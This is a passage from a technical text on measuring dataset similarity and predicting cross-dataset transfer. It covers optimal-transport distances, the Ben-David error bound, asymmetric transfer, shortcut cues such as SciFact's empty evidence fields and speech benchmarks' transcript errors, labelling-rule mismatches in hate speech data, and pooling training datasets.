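This definition detects some changes in labelling and misses others. If the hotel site and the paid readers label lukewarm reviews differently, the groups differ and the distance grows. But if two datasets contain the same reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped throughout, each group in one dataset has an identical group in the other. The distance is then zero, although a model trained on one dataset would get every example in the other wrong.

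Exact optimal transport is also slow. Its running time grows as n³ log n with the number of examples n, so doubling the data makes it take more than eight times as long. Nguyen and colleagues' faster version, s-OTDD, uses a random projection to turn each labelled example into a single number, sorts each dataset's numbers, compares the two sorted lists, and averages the results over many projections. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data.

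### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a model can do on the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is any model from a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers on the same word counts.

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the model's error rates on the target and the source.
- d(S, T) is a divergence between the two sets of inputs. To find it, take any two models in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference over all such pairs.
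- λ is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single model in H can reach. It measures whether one model could do both jobs.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

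The hotel and phone example shows how loose the bound is. The hotel model has a source error of 0.08. Suppose a classifier tells hotel reviews from phone posts with an error of 15%, so the proxy A-distance is 1.4 and half of it is 0.70. Suppose also that the best joint model matches both specialists, with errors of 0.08 on hotels and 0.22 on phones, so λ is 0.30. The bound is then 0.08 + 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.08, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The hotel model's actual error on phones was 0.30. The bound would fall below 0.5, the error of a coin toss, only if the dataset classifier's error were above 44%.

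One reason is that the divergence uses the worst pair of models in the whole class, although the developer has trained only one. It also counts every difference in the inputs that the class can detect, even one that has no effect on the task. The omitted sampling term can be larger still. For Ben-David and colleagues' product reviews, which have 1,600 features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews in each domain, this term is about 9.7 for 5,000 reviews at 95% confidence. They left it out of their experiments, but the distance term alone was still well above 0.5 with books and DVDs as sources.

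The proxy A-distance also underestimates the divergence in the bound, so substituting it, as in the example, does not give a guaranteed limit on the error. Computing the true divergence is impractical even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore used the formula only to predict how the error would vary, not its exact size. When the target was clothing reviews, sources farther from it did give higher errors.

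Estimating λ requires target labels, not just unlabelled data, because λ includes the error of h* on the target. In the example with swapped labels, the inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero, and a model may have no source error. But every model that is right on one dataset is wrong on the other, so λ is 1. If the inputs match but the two labelling rules disagree on 15% of them, λ is at least 0.15. A developer with enough target labels to estimate λ well could often train on the target directly. Ben-David and colleagues ignored λ for product reviews because words such as "excellent" or "waste" carry the same sentiment whatever the product. This was reasonable, but would not be if the rating rules differed.

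Their theory also covers a developer who has some labelled target examples and must decide whether to add source data. According to the formula that minimises the bound, even unlimited source data stop helping once the number of target examples reaches D / A². D measures the flexibility of the model class and equals 1,601 for a linear classifier on 1,600 features, while A combines the divergence and λ. With A at 0.715, chosen to resemble the review data, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. The constants come from a worst-case bound, so this number is only a rough guide, but the threshold should be higher for sources closer to the target.

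### How well distances predict transfer

In the largest recent test, the similarity between two datasets only weakly predicted how well a program built for one would perform on the other. Margraf and colleagues used evolutionary search to build image-processing programs for each of 38 datasets, ran each program on the other 37, and compared its score with the similarity of the two datasets. Over the 1,406 pairs, the best of six similarity measures had a correlation of 0.153 with the score and explained 2.3% of its variation. All six measures combined with the program's score on its own dataset explained 4% to 5%.

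The correlation reached about 0.5 for one measure within a narrow band of similarity, but this is weak evidence because it was the best result among many subsets. The programs are chains of simple filters, not neural networks, and many transferred so poorly that there was little success to predict. A transfer counted as successful if it scored at least 0.05 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Neural networks might show a clearer relationship.

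Nguyen and colleagues found that, for neural networks, s-OTDD had a correlation of 0.48 with transfer performance on text-classification datasets, which accounts for about 23% of the variation. The result did not carry over well to *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026), which ranked candidate sources by several measures and compared each ranking with the accuracy gained by adding the source to the target's training data. The s-OTDD ranking was only weakly related to the gain, and the relationship changed sign between benchmarks, so more distant sources sometimes helped more.

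Cadet and colleagues' own measure, RADAR, follows an example's embedding from layer to layer of a pretrained network and compares these paths within and between domains. It was the best measure in six of ten settings and among the top three in seven. But the version that worked best differed between text and images, so a developer would have to know which to use. Cadet and colleagues also measured the benefit of adding a source to target data, which differs from direct transfer. A source that adds something the target lacks may help when combined with target data and still be a poor substitute for it.

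Some distances have only been compared with other distances. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) treats OTDD as the ground truth and reports how closely a faster method agrees with it. High agreement shows that the faster method approximates OTDD well, but it is not evidence about transfer.

Research on humour gives a more encouraging result. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether a text is funny, using four datasets cut to 5,000 training examples each. They found that datasets with more similar embeddings often transferred better to each other, but they reported no correlation coefficient, and four datasets give only six pairs. The accuracies of one model, Mistral-7B, on a task where guessing gives 50%, also show a problem that better embeddings would not solve.

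| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Satirical headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91 | 62 | 75 | 72 |
| Dad jokes | 69 | 94 | 68 | 71 |
| Satirical headlines | 65 | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| One-liners | 64 | 51 | 67 | 95 |

### Why transfer can work in only one direction

The model trained on dad jokes scored 71% on one-liners, while the model trained on one-liners scored 51% on dad jokes, which is no better than guessing. The datasets were matched in size, and models trained and tested on the same dataset scored 94% and 95%, so neither dataset size nor a harder test set explains the gap.

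Cosine similarity, MMD, OTDD and the proxy A-distance are all symmetric, meaning they give the same number for A to B as for B to A. At best, a symmetric measure can predict the average of the transfer scores in the two directions. In the table above, differences between the two directions of the same pair make up 77% of the variation in the 12 transfer scores. A symmetric measure can therefore explain no more than 23% of the total variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48.

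Transfer can work better in one direction than the other for several reasons. A broad dataset may include almost everything in a narrow one, while the narrow one lacks much of what is in the broad one. Training on hotel and restaurant reviews would prepare a model for hotel reviews, but training on hotel reviews alone would not prepare it for restaurant reviews. One dataset may also lack information that the other has, as telephone speech lacks high frequencies. Differences in the texts alone can make transfer uneven, as happened with the trivia questions that were paired with several sets of texts. A model may also learn a shortcut from one dataset that isn't present in the other.

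Turgeman and colleagues think dad jokes worked well as a source because that type of humour is broad. Their embeddings fit this explanation poorly, since dad jokes were among the most uniform of the four datasets. The size of the gap also depends on the model, which a distance computed from the data alone cannot reflect. With LLaMA-2-7B, a second model trained on the same data, the two directions scored 70% and 62%, a gap of 8 points instead of 20.

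Detectors of AI-written text appear to show the same asymmetry. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four standard classifiers on 30 measurable properties of a text, such as its number of paragraphs, using two benchmarks. PAN CLEF has about 24,000 training texts, most of them long and many of them fiction. COLING has about 611,000 shorter texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The scores are F1.

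| Classifier | PAN → PAN | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

The detectors trained on PAN lost 19 to 30 points on COLING. Those trained on COLING did about as well on PAN as on their own test set, and one did better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety produces more robust detectors, or that COLING is the harder test. COLING also has 26 times as many training texts as PAN.

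The target drop gives the opposite result. Detectors trained on COLING score 13 to 19 points lower on PAN than detectors trained on PAN. The reverse gap on COLING is at most 11 points, and logistic regression shows no gap there. A detector that labeled every text AI-written would score about 77 on the COLING test sample, where 63% of the texts are AI-written, and about 78 on PAN's validation texts, where 64% are. None of the PAN-trained detectors beat that baseline on COLING, and the COLING-trained ones beat it on PAN by a few points at most. The COLING-trained detectors' scores did not fall on PAN, but they were already low on COLING.

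A developer who needs to predict transfer in one direction needs a directional measure, such as the language-model score. Another is the loss from transfer itself, estimated with small models that take little compute. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2025), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, train a simple model on each dataset, test each model on the other dataset, and subtract the error of a model trained and tested on the same dataset. This gives a target drop for each direction. Their Cross-Learning Score averages the two, but it also allows unequal weights, so a developer can put all the weight on source-to-target loss.

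Because the method uses the labels, it detects differences that distances on inputs miss. In the simplest case analysed, with linear decision rules and almost no noise, the score equals the angle between the two rules divided by 180°. Swapping the labels gives an angle of 180° and a score of 1, whereas OTDD would give zero. The drawbacks are that both datasets need labels and that a small model may transfer differently from the large one the developer will eventually use.

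Word overlap takes less computation to measure but is easily distorted. *Word Matters* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a source dataset's text consists of words that also occur in the target, for four summarisation datasets. The overlap was 8.89% with SAMSum, a set of short conversations, as the source and news articles as the target, but 1.62% with the two swapped. The measure divides by the size of the source, which favours small sources, and SAMSum is by far the smallest of the four datasets.

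They also report that the improvement from fine-tuning on the source, multiplied by a coefficient for the difficulty of the target, rises roughly linearly with overlap. Calculated from their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation over the 12 source–target pairs is 0.80 with that coefficient and 0.46 without it. The coefficient is more than six times as large for one target as for another, so much of the stronger correlation comes from the weighting.

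## Finding out what the model relies on

A transfer matrix shows that a model does worse on another dataset, but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A chest X-ray model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease needs different training data. A model that correctly applies one dataset's labelling rules to another dataset may only need new labels. Developers can tell such causes apart with four tests:

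1. Remove part of the input. If a model still does well, the rest of the input gives away some of the answers.
2. Re-label a sample of the target under the source's rules. If the model's score on the sample rises, the difference in rules caused some of its errors.
3. Collect fresh data by the source's own procedure. The topic, style and labelling rules stay nearly the same, so a lower score suggests that the model has fitted something peculiar to the original collection.
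4. Change one property of the input and keep the rest fixed. If the output changes although the right answer has not, the model relies on that property.

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of the input. For example, in natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the baseline gets only the second. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that language models given a few examples could answer many multiple-choice questions without seeing the question.

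A high partial-input score shows that a model could ignore the missing part of the input, but not that it does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context of inference examples by hand so that any model that ignored the context had to fail. Models that saw the whole input still got most of them right. A low score rules out only one way a dataset can be flawed, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out.

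### A label that missing evidence gave away

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, studied a task in which a model decides whether a passage of evidence supports a medical claim, refutes it, or does not give enough information. The study used two datasets. SciFact has 1,409 claims that experts wrote from citations in scientific papers, and HealthVer has 14,330 pairs of claims and evidence based on real health queries. Kumar fine-tuned three small language models and BioLinkBERT, a biomedical text classifier, on 1,008 examples from each dataset. The scores are macro-F1.

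| Model | SciFact → SciFact | SciFact → HealthVer | HealthVer → HealthVer | HealthVer → SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

The three language models trained on SciFact scored 86–88 on its test set but 36–44 on HealthVer, and BioLinkBERT's score fell further. Three of the four models transferred better from HealthVer to SciFact.

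The cause was the evidence field, which in the SciFact training data was empty for all 243 "not enough information" examples and for none of the other 765. A rule that answers "not enough information" when the field is empty and "supports" otherwise would be right on 73% of these examples without using the text of the claim or the evidence. In HealthVer, claims with this label come with a passage that is relevant but inconclusive, so the cue is missing. All four SciFact-trained models had a perfect F1 for the label on SciFact. On HealthVer, BioLinkBERT gave the label to one of the 727 examples that should have had it, and answered "supports" for 647 of the rest.

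The empty fields came from how the examples were prepared. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), who introduced SciFact in *Fact or Fiction*, had annotators read abstracts for every claim, including claims that the abstracts did not settle. Following common practice, Kumar gave the models only the sentences that the annotators had marked as evidence, and the unsettled claims had none. Wadden and colleagues had tested for shortcuts with a model given only the claim. It did poorly, which suggested that the wording of the claims revealed little about the labels, but this test could not detect a cue in the evidence field. A baseline given only the length of the evidence would have detected it.

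The shortcut also changed the ranking of models. Mistral-7B beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that Kumar used without fine-tuning, by 88.4 to 85.6 on SciFact, but GPT-4o led by an average of 87.3 to 82.6 on "supports" and "refutes" alone. Only Mistral-7B correctly labeled the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", which had no evidence attached. GPT-4o answered "refutes", which is factually correct but doesn't match the dataset's label. Kumar credits fine-tuning with teaching Mistral-7B to attend to the evidence, but the model could label this claim correctly just by detecting that the evidence was missing.

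The target drops do not support Kumar's argument that the difference between the two directions rules out an ordinary change of domain as the cause. On HealthVer, Mistral-7B trained on SciFact scored 20.8 points below the version trained on HealthVer. On SciFact, the HealthVer-trained version scored 19.1 points below the SciFact-trained one. Qwen2.5-3B lost far more going from HealthVer to SciFact than in the other direction. SciFact is also the easier test (GPT-4o scored 85.6 on it and 53.2 on HealthVer), which raises the scores of models moved to it.

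The scores for each label are better evidence. About two thirds of Mistral-7B's 20.8-point loss on HealthVer came from the "not enough information" label. Its F1 on that label was 20.1, compared with 62.7 for the version trained on HealthVer. A direct test would be to fill SciFact's empty fields with sentences from the abstracts that the annotators read, retrain the models and see whether they still failed on HealthVer.

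### Speech benchmarks and their acoustic cues

Shortcuts can also depend on details of the recording. Lebryk and colleagues at the voice-AI company Hume AI tested 11 speech recognisers on passages where the sound alone does not determine the benchmark's transcript. A model that reproduces the transcript anyway must be using something else. The team built three probes on this idea.

The first test counts how often models reproduce mistakes in VoxPopuli's official transcripts. To find the mistakes, researchers ran four models that are accurate at the level of individual speech sounds and flagged every place where all four disagreed with the official transcript. They found 1,113 likely mistakes, in about 40% of the clips, and 93% of these mistakes also appeared in a set of human corrections. In one clip the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript leaves out "Thank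 you", and so did six of the 11 models tested. On mistakes that human annotators had found, Cohere's model reproduced the official version 52% of the time and OpenAI's Whisper 8%.

For the second probe in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird replaced spoken numbers with silence and counted how often a model still wrote the missing number. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models did so in 30–40% of cases. They give the example of a speech about the "2011 draft budget", in which one model wrote the year although it had been silenced.

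A model can sometimes guess a number from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers measured how much more likely the number was under the model when it was given the recording than when it was given silence. They repeated the measurement with synthetic voices reading the same 115 sentences. For Cohere's model, the measure was 1.52 on the real recordings, 0.92 when the voice copied a new speaker from the same parliament, and 0.54 with a generic voice. Whisper's rose from 0.70 on the real recordings to 1.01 with the generic voice, so synthetic speech does not lower the measure for every model.

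The third probe tests spelling conventions. VoxPopuli transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister", which sound the same. The researchers measured how often each model matched each dataset's convention and took the lower figure as its score. Always using one spelling scores 0%, and picking at random scores at most 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, some about 90%. LibriSpeech's transcripts also vary between "any one" and "anyone", and eight models scored above 50% on that pair, so they were distinguishing recordings within a single dataset.

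As a control, the researchers applied VoxPopuli's original procedure to the European Parliament recordings from June 2026 and found the same kinds of transcript mistakes. For LibriSpeech, they used 2026 audiobook recordings by 14 new readers. The table shows how often, in percent, models reproduced wrong transcripts. The last two columns use the original VoxPopuli clips, either cut to a few words around the mistake or followed by eight seconds of unrelated conversation.

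| Model | VoxPopuli | Fresh parliament recordings | Clip cut to the mistake | Conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 19 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Average of the other five | 5 | 11 | 6 | 3 |

On VoxPopuli, the six models named in the table reproduced mistakes at an average rate 17 points higher than the other five. On the fresh recordings, the gap was only 4 points. It narrowed partly because the other five reproduced more mistakes on the fresh recordings, so a rate of about 10% may be normal there. Much of the behaviour was therefore tied to VoxPopuli, but not in every model, since Phi-4 did not improve at all on the fresh recordings.

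The researchers cut or extended the clips, which changed what surrounded a mistake but not the words themselves. Five of the six models reproduced far fewer mistakes when unrelated conversation followed the clip, but not when another VoxPopuli clip did. The same five models reproduced mistakes at a rate 4 to 10 points higher when the researchers added VoxPopuli audio to synthetic copies of the fresh speakers than when they added other speech. Granite Speech, the sixth model, responded to neither change, so it may depend on different cues.

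The models could transcribe the disputed words correctly. In a set of VoxPopuli clips that open with a spoken thank-you missing from the dataset's transcript, Cohere's model never transcribed the thank-you when given the whole clip, but did so 94% of the time when given only the opening. Granite Speech and Phi-4 left it out of their transcripts but included it in 39% and 61% of cases, respectively, when asked to translate the same audio into Spanish.

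The researchers also compared a model's internal activity when VoxPopuli audio followed a clip with its activity when other speech followed the same clip. This gave a single direction. Removing it from one layer of Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet cut the share of reproduced mistakes by more than 80%. The word error rate rose against the official transcripts but fell by 25–40% against corrected ones, so the models transcribed the speech more accurately when they followed the benchmark's conventions less.

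A model can thus overfit a benchmark without getting worse elsewhere. When a generic synthetic voice read the corrected sentences, Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Granite Speech reproduced the official transcript's mistake in less than 2% of cases. Reproducing these mistakes on the benchmark raises their score there, and so their source drop, while their transcripts of other speech still match the audio. Collecting more varied speech to repair such a drop could waste money, because the benchmark score was too high to begin with.

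The researchers also found that speaker overlap does not explain the behaviour. In the widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but the six models reproduced mistakes slightly less often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

### Different labelling rules

A model can also do badly on another dataset without relying on any shortcut, if the people who labelled that dataset followed different rules. This is a familiar problem in hate speech research. Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) found that some label categories work better than others as training data for a different dataset (*How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models...*).

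*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) shows how much datasets' rules for labelling hate speech differ. Dynamic, a set of texts written to fool classifiers, does not count attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. MHS, a set of social-media comments, counts hostility towards anyone because of an innate characteristic. The same insult to white people could therefore be hate speech in MHS but not in Dynamic.

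The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on each of three datasets. Each version had a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on its own dataset's test set. The version trained on MHS scored 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to probe specific abilities. A model that labeled every HateCheck text harmless would score 0.24. The researchers do not attribute these drops to differences in definitions, because the datasets also differ in their texts and annotators.

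Researchers sometimes change the rules after labelling by reducing several labels to two. Annotators of HateXplain, a set of social-media posts, marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Paschalides and colleagues counted offensive posts as not hateful, while *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) left them out. Offensive posts are the hardest to classify. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, labelled 42% of them hate speech when choosing among the three labels. Leaving them out makes the test easier, so the two studies' scores on HateXplain are not comparable.

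A developer can isolate the effect of the definition by changing only the definition in a language model's written instructions. Paschalides and colleagues ran seven models on identical texts with and without each dataset's own definition. In 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels eight times, reduced it eight times and had no clear effect 12 times. Adding the definition changed one model's answers on almost a fifth of the texts in the Dynamic dataset, but that model's macro-F1 changed by less than a point.

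Some of those changes may come from the wording and not the meaning. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) controls for this by also paraphrasing a definition and counting how many answers change. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the model responds to the definition's meaning. Definitions can also become a shortcut. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) warns that if every training example from a dataset comes with the same guidelines, the model can use them to recognise the dataset.

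Re-labelling is a more direct test, but it needs a control. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers re-label texts from several collections under five definitions. They had also trained a classifier on each dataset's original labels. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in percent, first on the original labels and then on the new labels that follow its training dataset's definition.

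| Trained on | Hate-speech tweets | Facebook posts | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech tweets | 82 → 64 | 79 → 58 | 75 → 59 |
| Wikipedia comments, labelled for toxicity | 77 → 73 | 81 → 77 | 74 → 85 |

The model trained on tweets scored 18 points lower on re-labelled tweets from its own dataset, although the new labels followed that dataset's stated definition. The crowd workers evidently did not apply the rule that the original annotators had used in practice, so the model's lower scores on the other two sets are not evidence about those sets' labelling rules. The Wikipedia model passed the control, scoring 85% on its own re-labelled texts. Its scores on the other two sets fell slightly instead of rising, so there is no sign that different labelling rules had lowered its original scores. Each set had at most 250 texts, so a difference of four points could be chance. The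 workers also often disagreed with one another.

Using a language model as the annotator is cheaper but needs the same control. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine language models, most of them from 2024, definitions of toxicity from other datasets. The models partly followed these definitions, flagging 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts under narrow ones and usually too many under broad ones. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so it cannot be used to detect a mismatch. Adding the correct definition or examples to the prompt fixed only about a third of the errors the models had made without them.

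### Telling a labelling mismatch from a failure to generalise

In the invented example, the hotel model scored 70% on the phone posts, eight points below the model trained on phones. To find out how much of this gap comes from the labelling rules, the developer mixes 300 random phone posts with 300 hotel reviews. Annotators then label them all by the hotel rule, without seeing the original labels. If they often disagree with the original labels on the hotel reviews, they have not learned the rule, and their labels for the phone posts are not usable.

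Suppose they pass this check and change the label of 30 phone posts. There are only two labels, so the model's answer on each of those posts matches either the old label or the new one. If it matches the new label on 24 and the old one on six, its score rises from 210 correct out of 300 (70%) to 228 (76%). The labelling rules then account for about six of the eight points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points, so 300 posts are enough to show that the rules matter but not to measure their share precisely.

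If the score does not rise, the hotel model has failed to generalise, and the developer can look for a shortcut by removing or changing parts of the input. If the score rises nearly to the phone model's, the hotel model transfers well but applies the wrong rule for phones. A modest number of phone posts labelled by the phone rule might correct that.

Re-labelling is impossible when the label is a fact, such as a person's income. The developer can instead give more weight to source examples that resemble the target and train again. If most of the lost performance doesn't return, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) found that reweighting recovered at most 15% of the lost performance in its datasets, while correcting the model on less than a third of the input features recovered 90%. Reweighting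 can also fail because there are too few examples, which the study gives as a likely reason for its own result. A poor result is therefore weaker evidence of a changed relation when the datasets are small.

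## Training on several datasets at once

Developers pool training datasets mainly to stop a model from relying on a cue that works in only one dataset, by adding others in which the cue fails. For speech, a pooled model beat each single-dataset model on the test set from that model's own dataset. Other pools have not helped, and some have made the model worse.

### Why pooling can help

Suppose a developer has four datasets of equal size, each with as many positive as negative examples. In the first, an accidental cue predicts the label 90% of the time. In the other three, it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A genuine sign of the label is right 80% of the time in all four. A model trained on the first dataset alone does better by following the cue. Across all four, the cue is right only 60% of the time, so training on them together favours the genuine sign. On a fifth dataset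 without the cue, training on all four instead of the first alone raises accuracy from 50% to 80%.

This works only if the added datasets contradict the cue. Adding HealthVer to Kumar's SciFact data would teach the model to recognise inconclusive passages, but would not correct the model's rule about empty evidence fields, because HealthVer has no empty fields. The rule would still fail on a third dataset where the field was empty for some other reason.

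It also helps if the model cannot easily tell the datasets apart. If it can, it may follow the cue in the first dataset and the genuine sign in the other three. It would then be right 82.5% of the time across the pool, compared with 80% using the genuine sign alone. This works on the four datasets, but on a fifth, the model's behaviour depends on which of the four the new examples resemble. Networks can usually identify an example's dataset, so this risk is common.

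### Three cases, from full recovery to no clear gain

Vampire is a program that proves theorems by deriving new logical statements from old ones, repeatedly choosing which statement to work on next. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained a small neural network to make that choice. They used four sets of problems. One was TPTP, a library of problems from many sources, and the other three were exported from Mizar, Isabelle and Coq, which are systems for writing machine-checked proofs.

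Each network helped on the dataset it was trained on. Out of 5,000 unseen problems per dataset, the number Vampire solved rose from 1,543 to 3,101 for Mizar, from 2,178 to 2,715 for Isabelle, and from 399 to 772 for Coq. On the other datasets, the trained networks soon did worse than Vampire's built-in rule. The only exception was the TPTP network on Mizar problems, but TPTP includes 1,840 problems from Mizar. Removing these and retraining eliminated that advantage too.

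They then trained one network of the same size on 75,500 problems from all four sets. It solved 100.0% as many problems as the dedicated network on TPTP, 99.4% on Mizar, 101.4% on Isabelle and 95.3% on Coq. Training took 17 days, compared with about a day and a half for TPTP alone.

The pooled network may still have learned a separate strategy for each of the four sets. The sets encode logic in different ways, and the researchers suspect that the network detects the encoding and adjusts its choices to it. They tested it only on the sets it was trained on, and for TPTP they used the training problems themselves. The result is good evidence that one small network can replace four, but not that it would help on a fifth set.

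In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) did test on datasets outside the training pool. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to predict whether Google's Gemma-3-4B would answer a question wrong. The probes read the model's activity just before it began to answer. For each dataset in turn, they trained a probe on all the other datasets for the same task and tested it on the one left out. The scores are average AUROCs.

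| Probe trained on | Nine medical datasets | Five reading-comprehension datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One other dataset | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All the other datasets | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The target dataset | 0.637 | 0.759 |

Pooling recovered nearly all of the loss on medical questions and all of it on reading comprehension. However, the target-trained probe is a weak reference because it had only about 420 examples, and some datasets contained very few wrong answers. On iCliniq, a set of online consultations where Gemma got eight of 130 test questions wrong, the target-trained probe scored 0.479, worse than guessing, while the pooled probe scored 0.833. The pooled medical probe had about eight times as many examples as a single-source probe, so its gain could come from more data, more varied data or both.

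The gain did not extend to a different task. Probes trained on all the medical datasets averaged 0.500 on reading comprehension, and probes trained on reading comprehension averaged 0.489 on medical questions. Pooling datasets for one task did not produce probes that could predict Gemma's mistakes in general.

Šavelka, Westermann and Benyekhlef (2021) found much less benefit in *Cross-Domain Generalization and Knowledge Transfer in Transformers Trained on Legal Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to pick out the sentences in a court decision that state the facts of the case. The three datasets were decisions on American veterans' appeals, case summaries for law students, and judgments of the Supreme Court of India. They measured performance with F1 scores.

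| Trained on | Veterans' appeals | Case summaries | Indian judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' appeals | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Case summaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Indian judgments | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| The two datasets other than the target | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Adding the other two datasets to the target's own data left the score unchanged or lowered it by 0.01. When the target dataset was outside the pool, training on two datasets instead of the better single one changed the score by +0.01, +0.04 and −0.02. Pooling was at least a safe choice, because it avoided training on the worst source alone, such as veterans' appeals when the target was Indian judgments.

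Training on all three datasets hurt a simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases. Its score on case summaries fell to 0.68, from 0.78 when it trained on the summaries alone. The pretrained model could apparently fit all three kinds of text at once, while the simpler one had to compromise between them.

### Building the pool

A developer must first decide how often to train on each dataset. Shuffling everything together weights the datasets by size. In the Facebook speech pool, telephone calls would then make up 51% of the audio and the Wall Street Journal readings 1.8%. With equal weights, each dataset supplies 20%, but the model trains on each hour of newspaper readings 28 times as often as on an hour of telephone calls, and may memorise the readings. Weighting by the square root of size gives 35% telephone calls and 7% newspaper readings.

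Capping the large datasets makes the choice of sampling method less important. In *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering*, Friedman, Dodge and Chen took at most 75,000 examples from each of six datasets and drew about equal numbers from each at every training step. Their pooled model averaged an F1 of 81.6, against 80.5 for models trained on one dataset, and did better on all six. Sampling more from the datasets on which the pooled model lagged furthest behind gave 81.4, no better than sampling equally. The pooled model reached its best score on different datasets at different times, so any single stopping point is a compromise.

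Different projects rarely use the same categories, so the developer next has to map their labels onto a common set, usually the coarsest. Šavelka and colleagues reduced three schemes to "states facts" and "does not". They counted a sentence as stating facts if it was labelled as evidence in the veterans' appeals, appeared in the section headed "Facts" in the summaries, or described the events that led to the case in the Indian judgments. These definitions overlap but differ, and the resulting shares of positive sentences were 39%, 42% and 19% respectively. A difference like that is a reason to re-label a sample of each dataset under one rule before pooling.

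Pooling datasets with conflicting rules gives the model contradictory examples. In the invented example, "fine, does the job" is negative under the hotel rule and positive under the phone rule. A model trained on both datasets can predict the more common label, or it can learn to recognise which dataset a review comes from and apply that dataset's rule. Only the second gives high scores on both test sets, so training pushes the model towards recognising the dataset.

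If the developer cannot reconcile the rules and will use the model only on the datasets in the pool, it makes sense to tell the model which dataset each example comes from. The simplest way is a tag in the input. Friedman and colleagues instead added a small module for each dataset, about 1% of the network's parameters, to a shared network. This raised the average F1 on the six datasets from 81.6 to 82.2. New datasets have no module, so for those they averaged the six existing ones. On six unseen datasets, the averaged version scored 63.5, compared with 62.1 for ordinary pooling.

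Using information about which dataset each training example came from does not always help a model on new data. Lee, Dobbins and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*, trained models to find names, dates and other identifying details in medical notes. They made the labels consistent across their datasets, trained on two and tested on a third. One of their models also predicted which dataset each sentence came from. Another had both shared and dataset-specific parameters, and they dropped the dataset-specific ones at test time.

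| F1 on the dataset left out | Discharge notes | Mixed notes of diabetic patients | Psychiatric notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two single sources | 75.2 | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary pooling | 79.5 | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| Also predicts the dataset | 81.7 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Separates shared and specific parameters | 80.6 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

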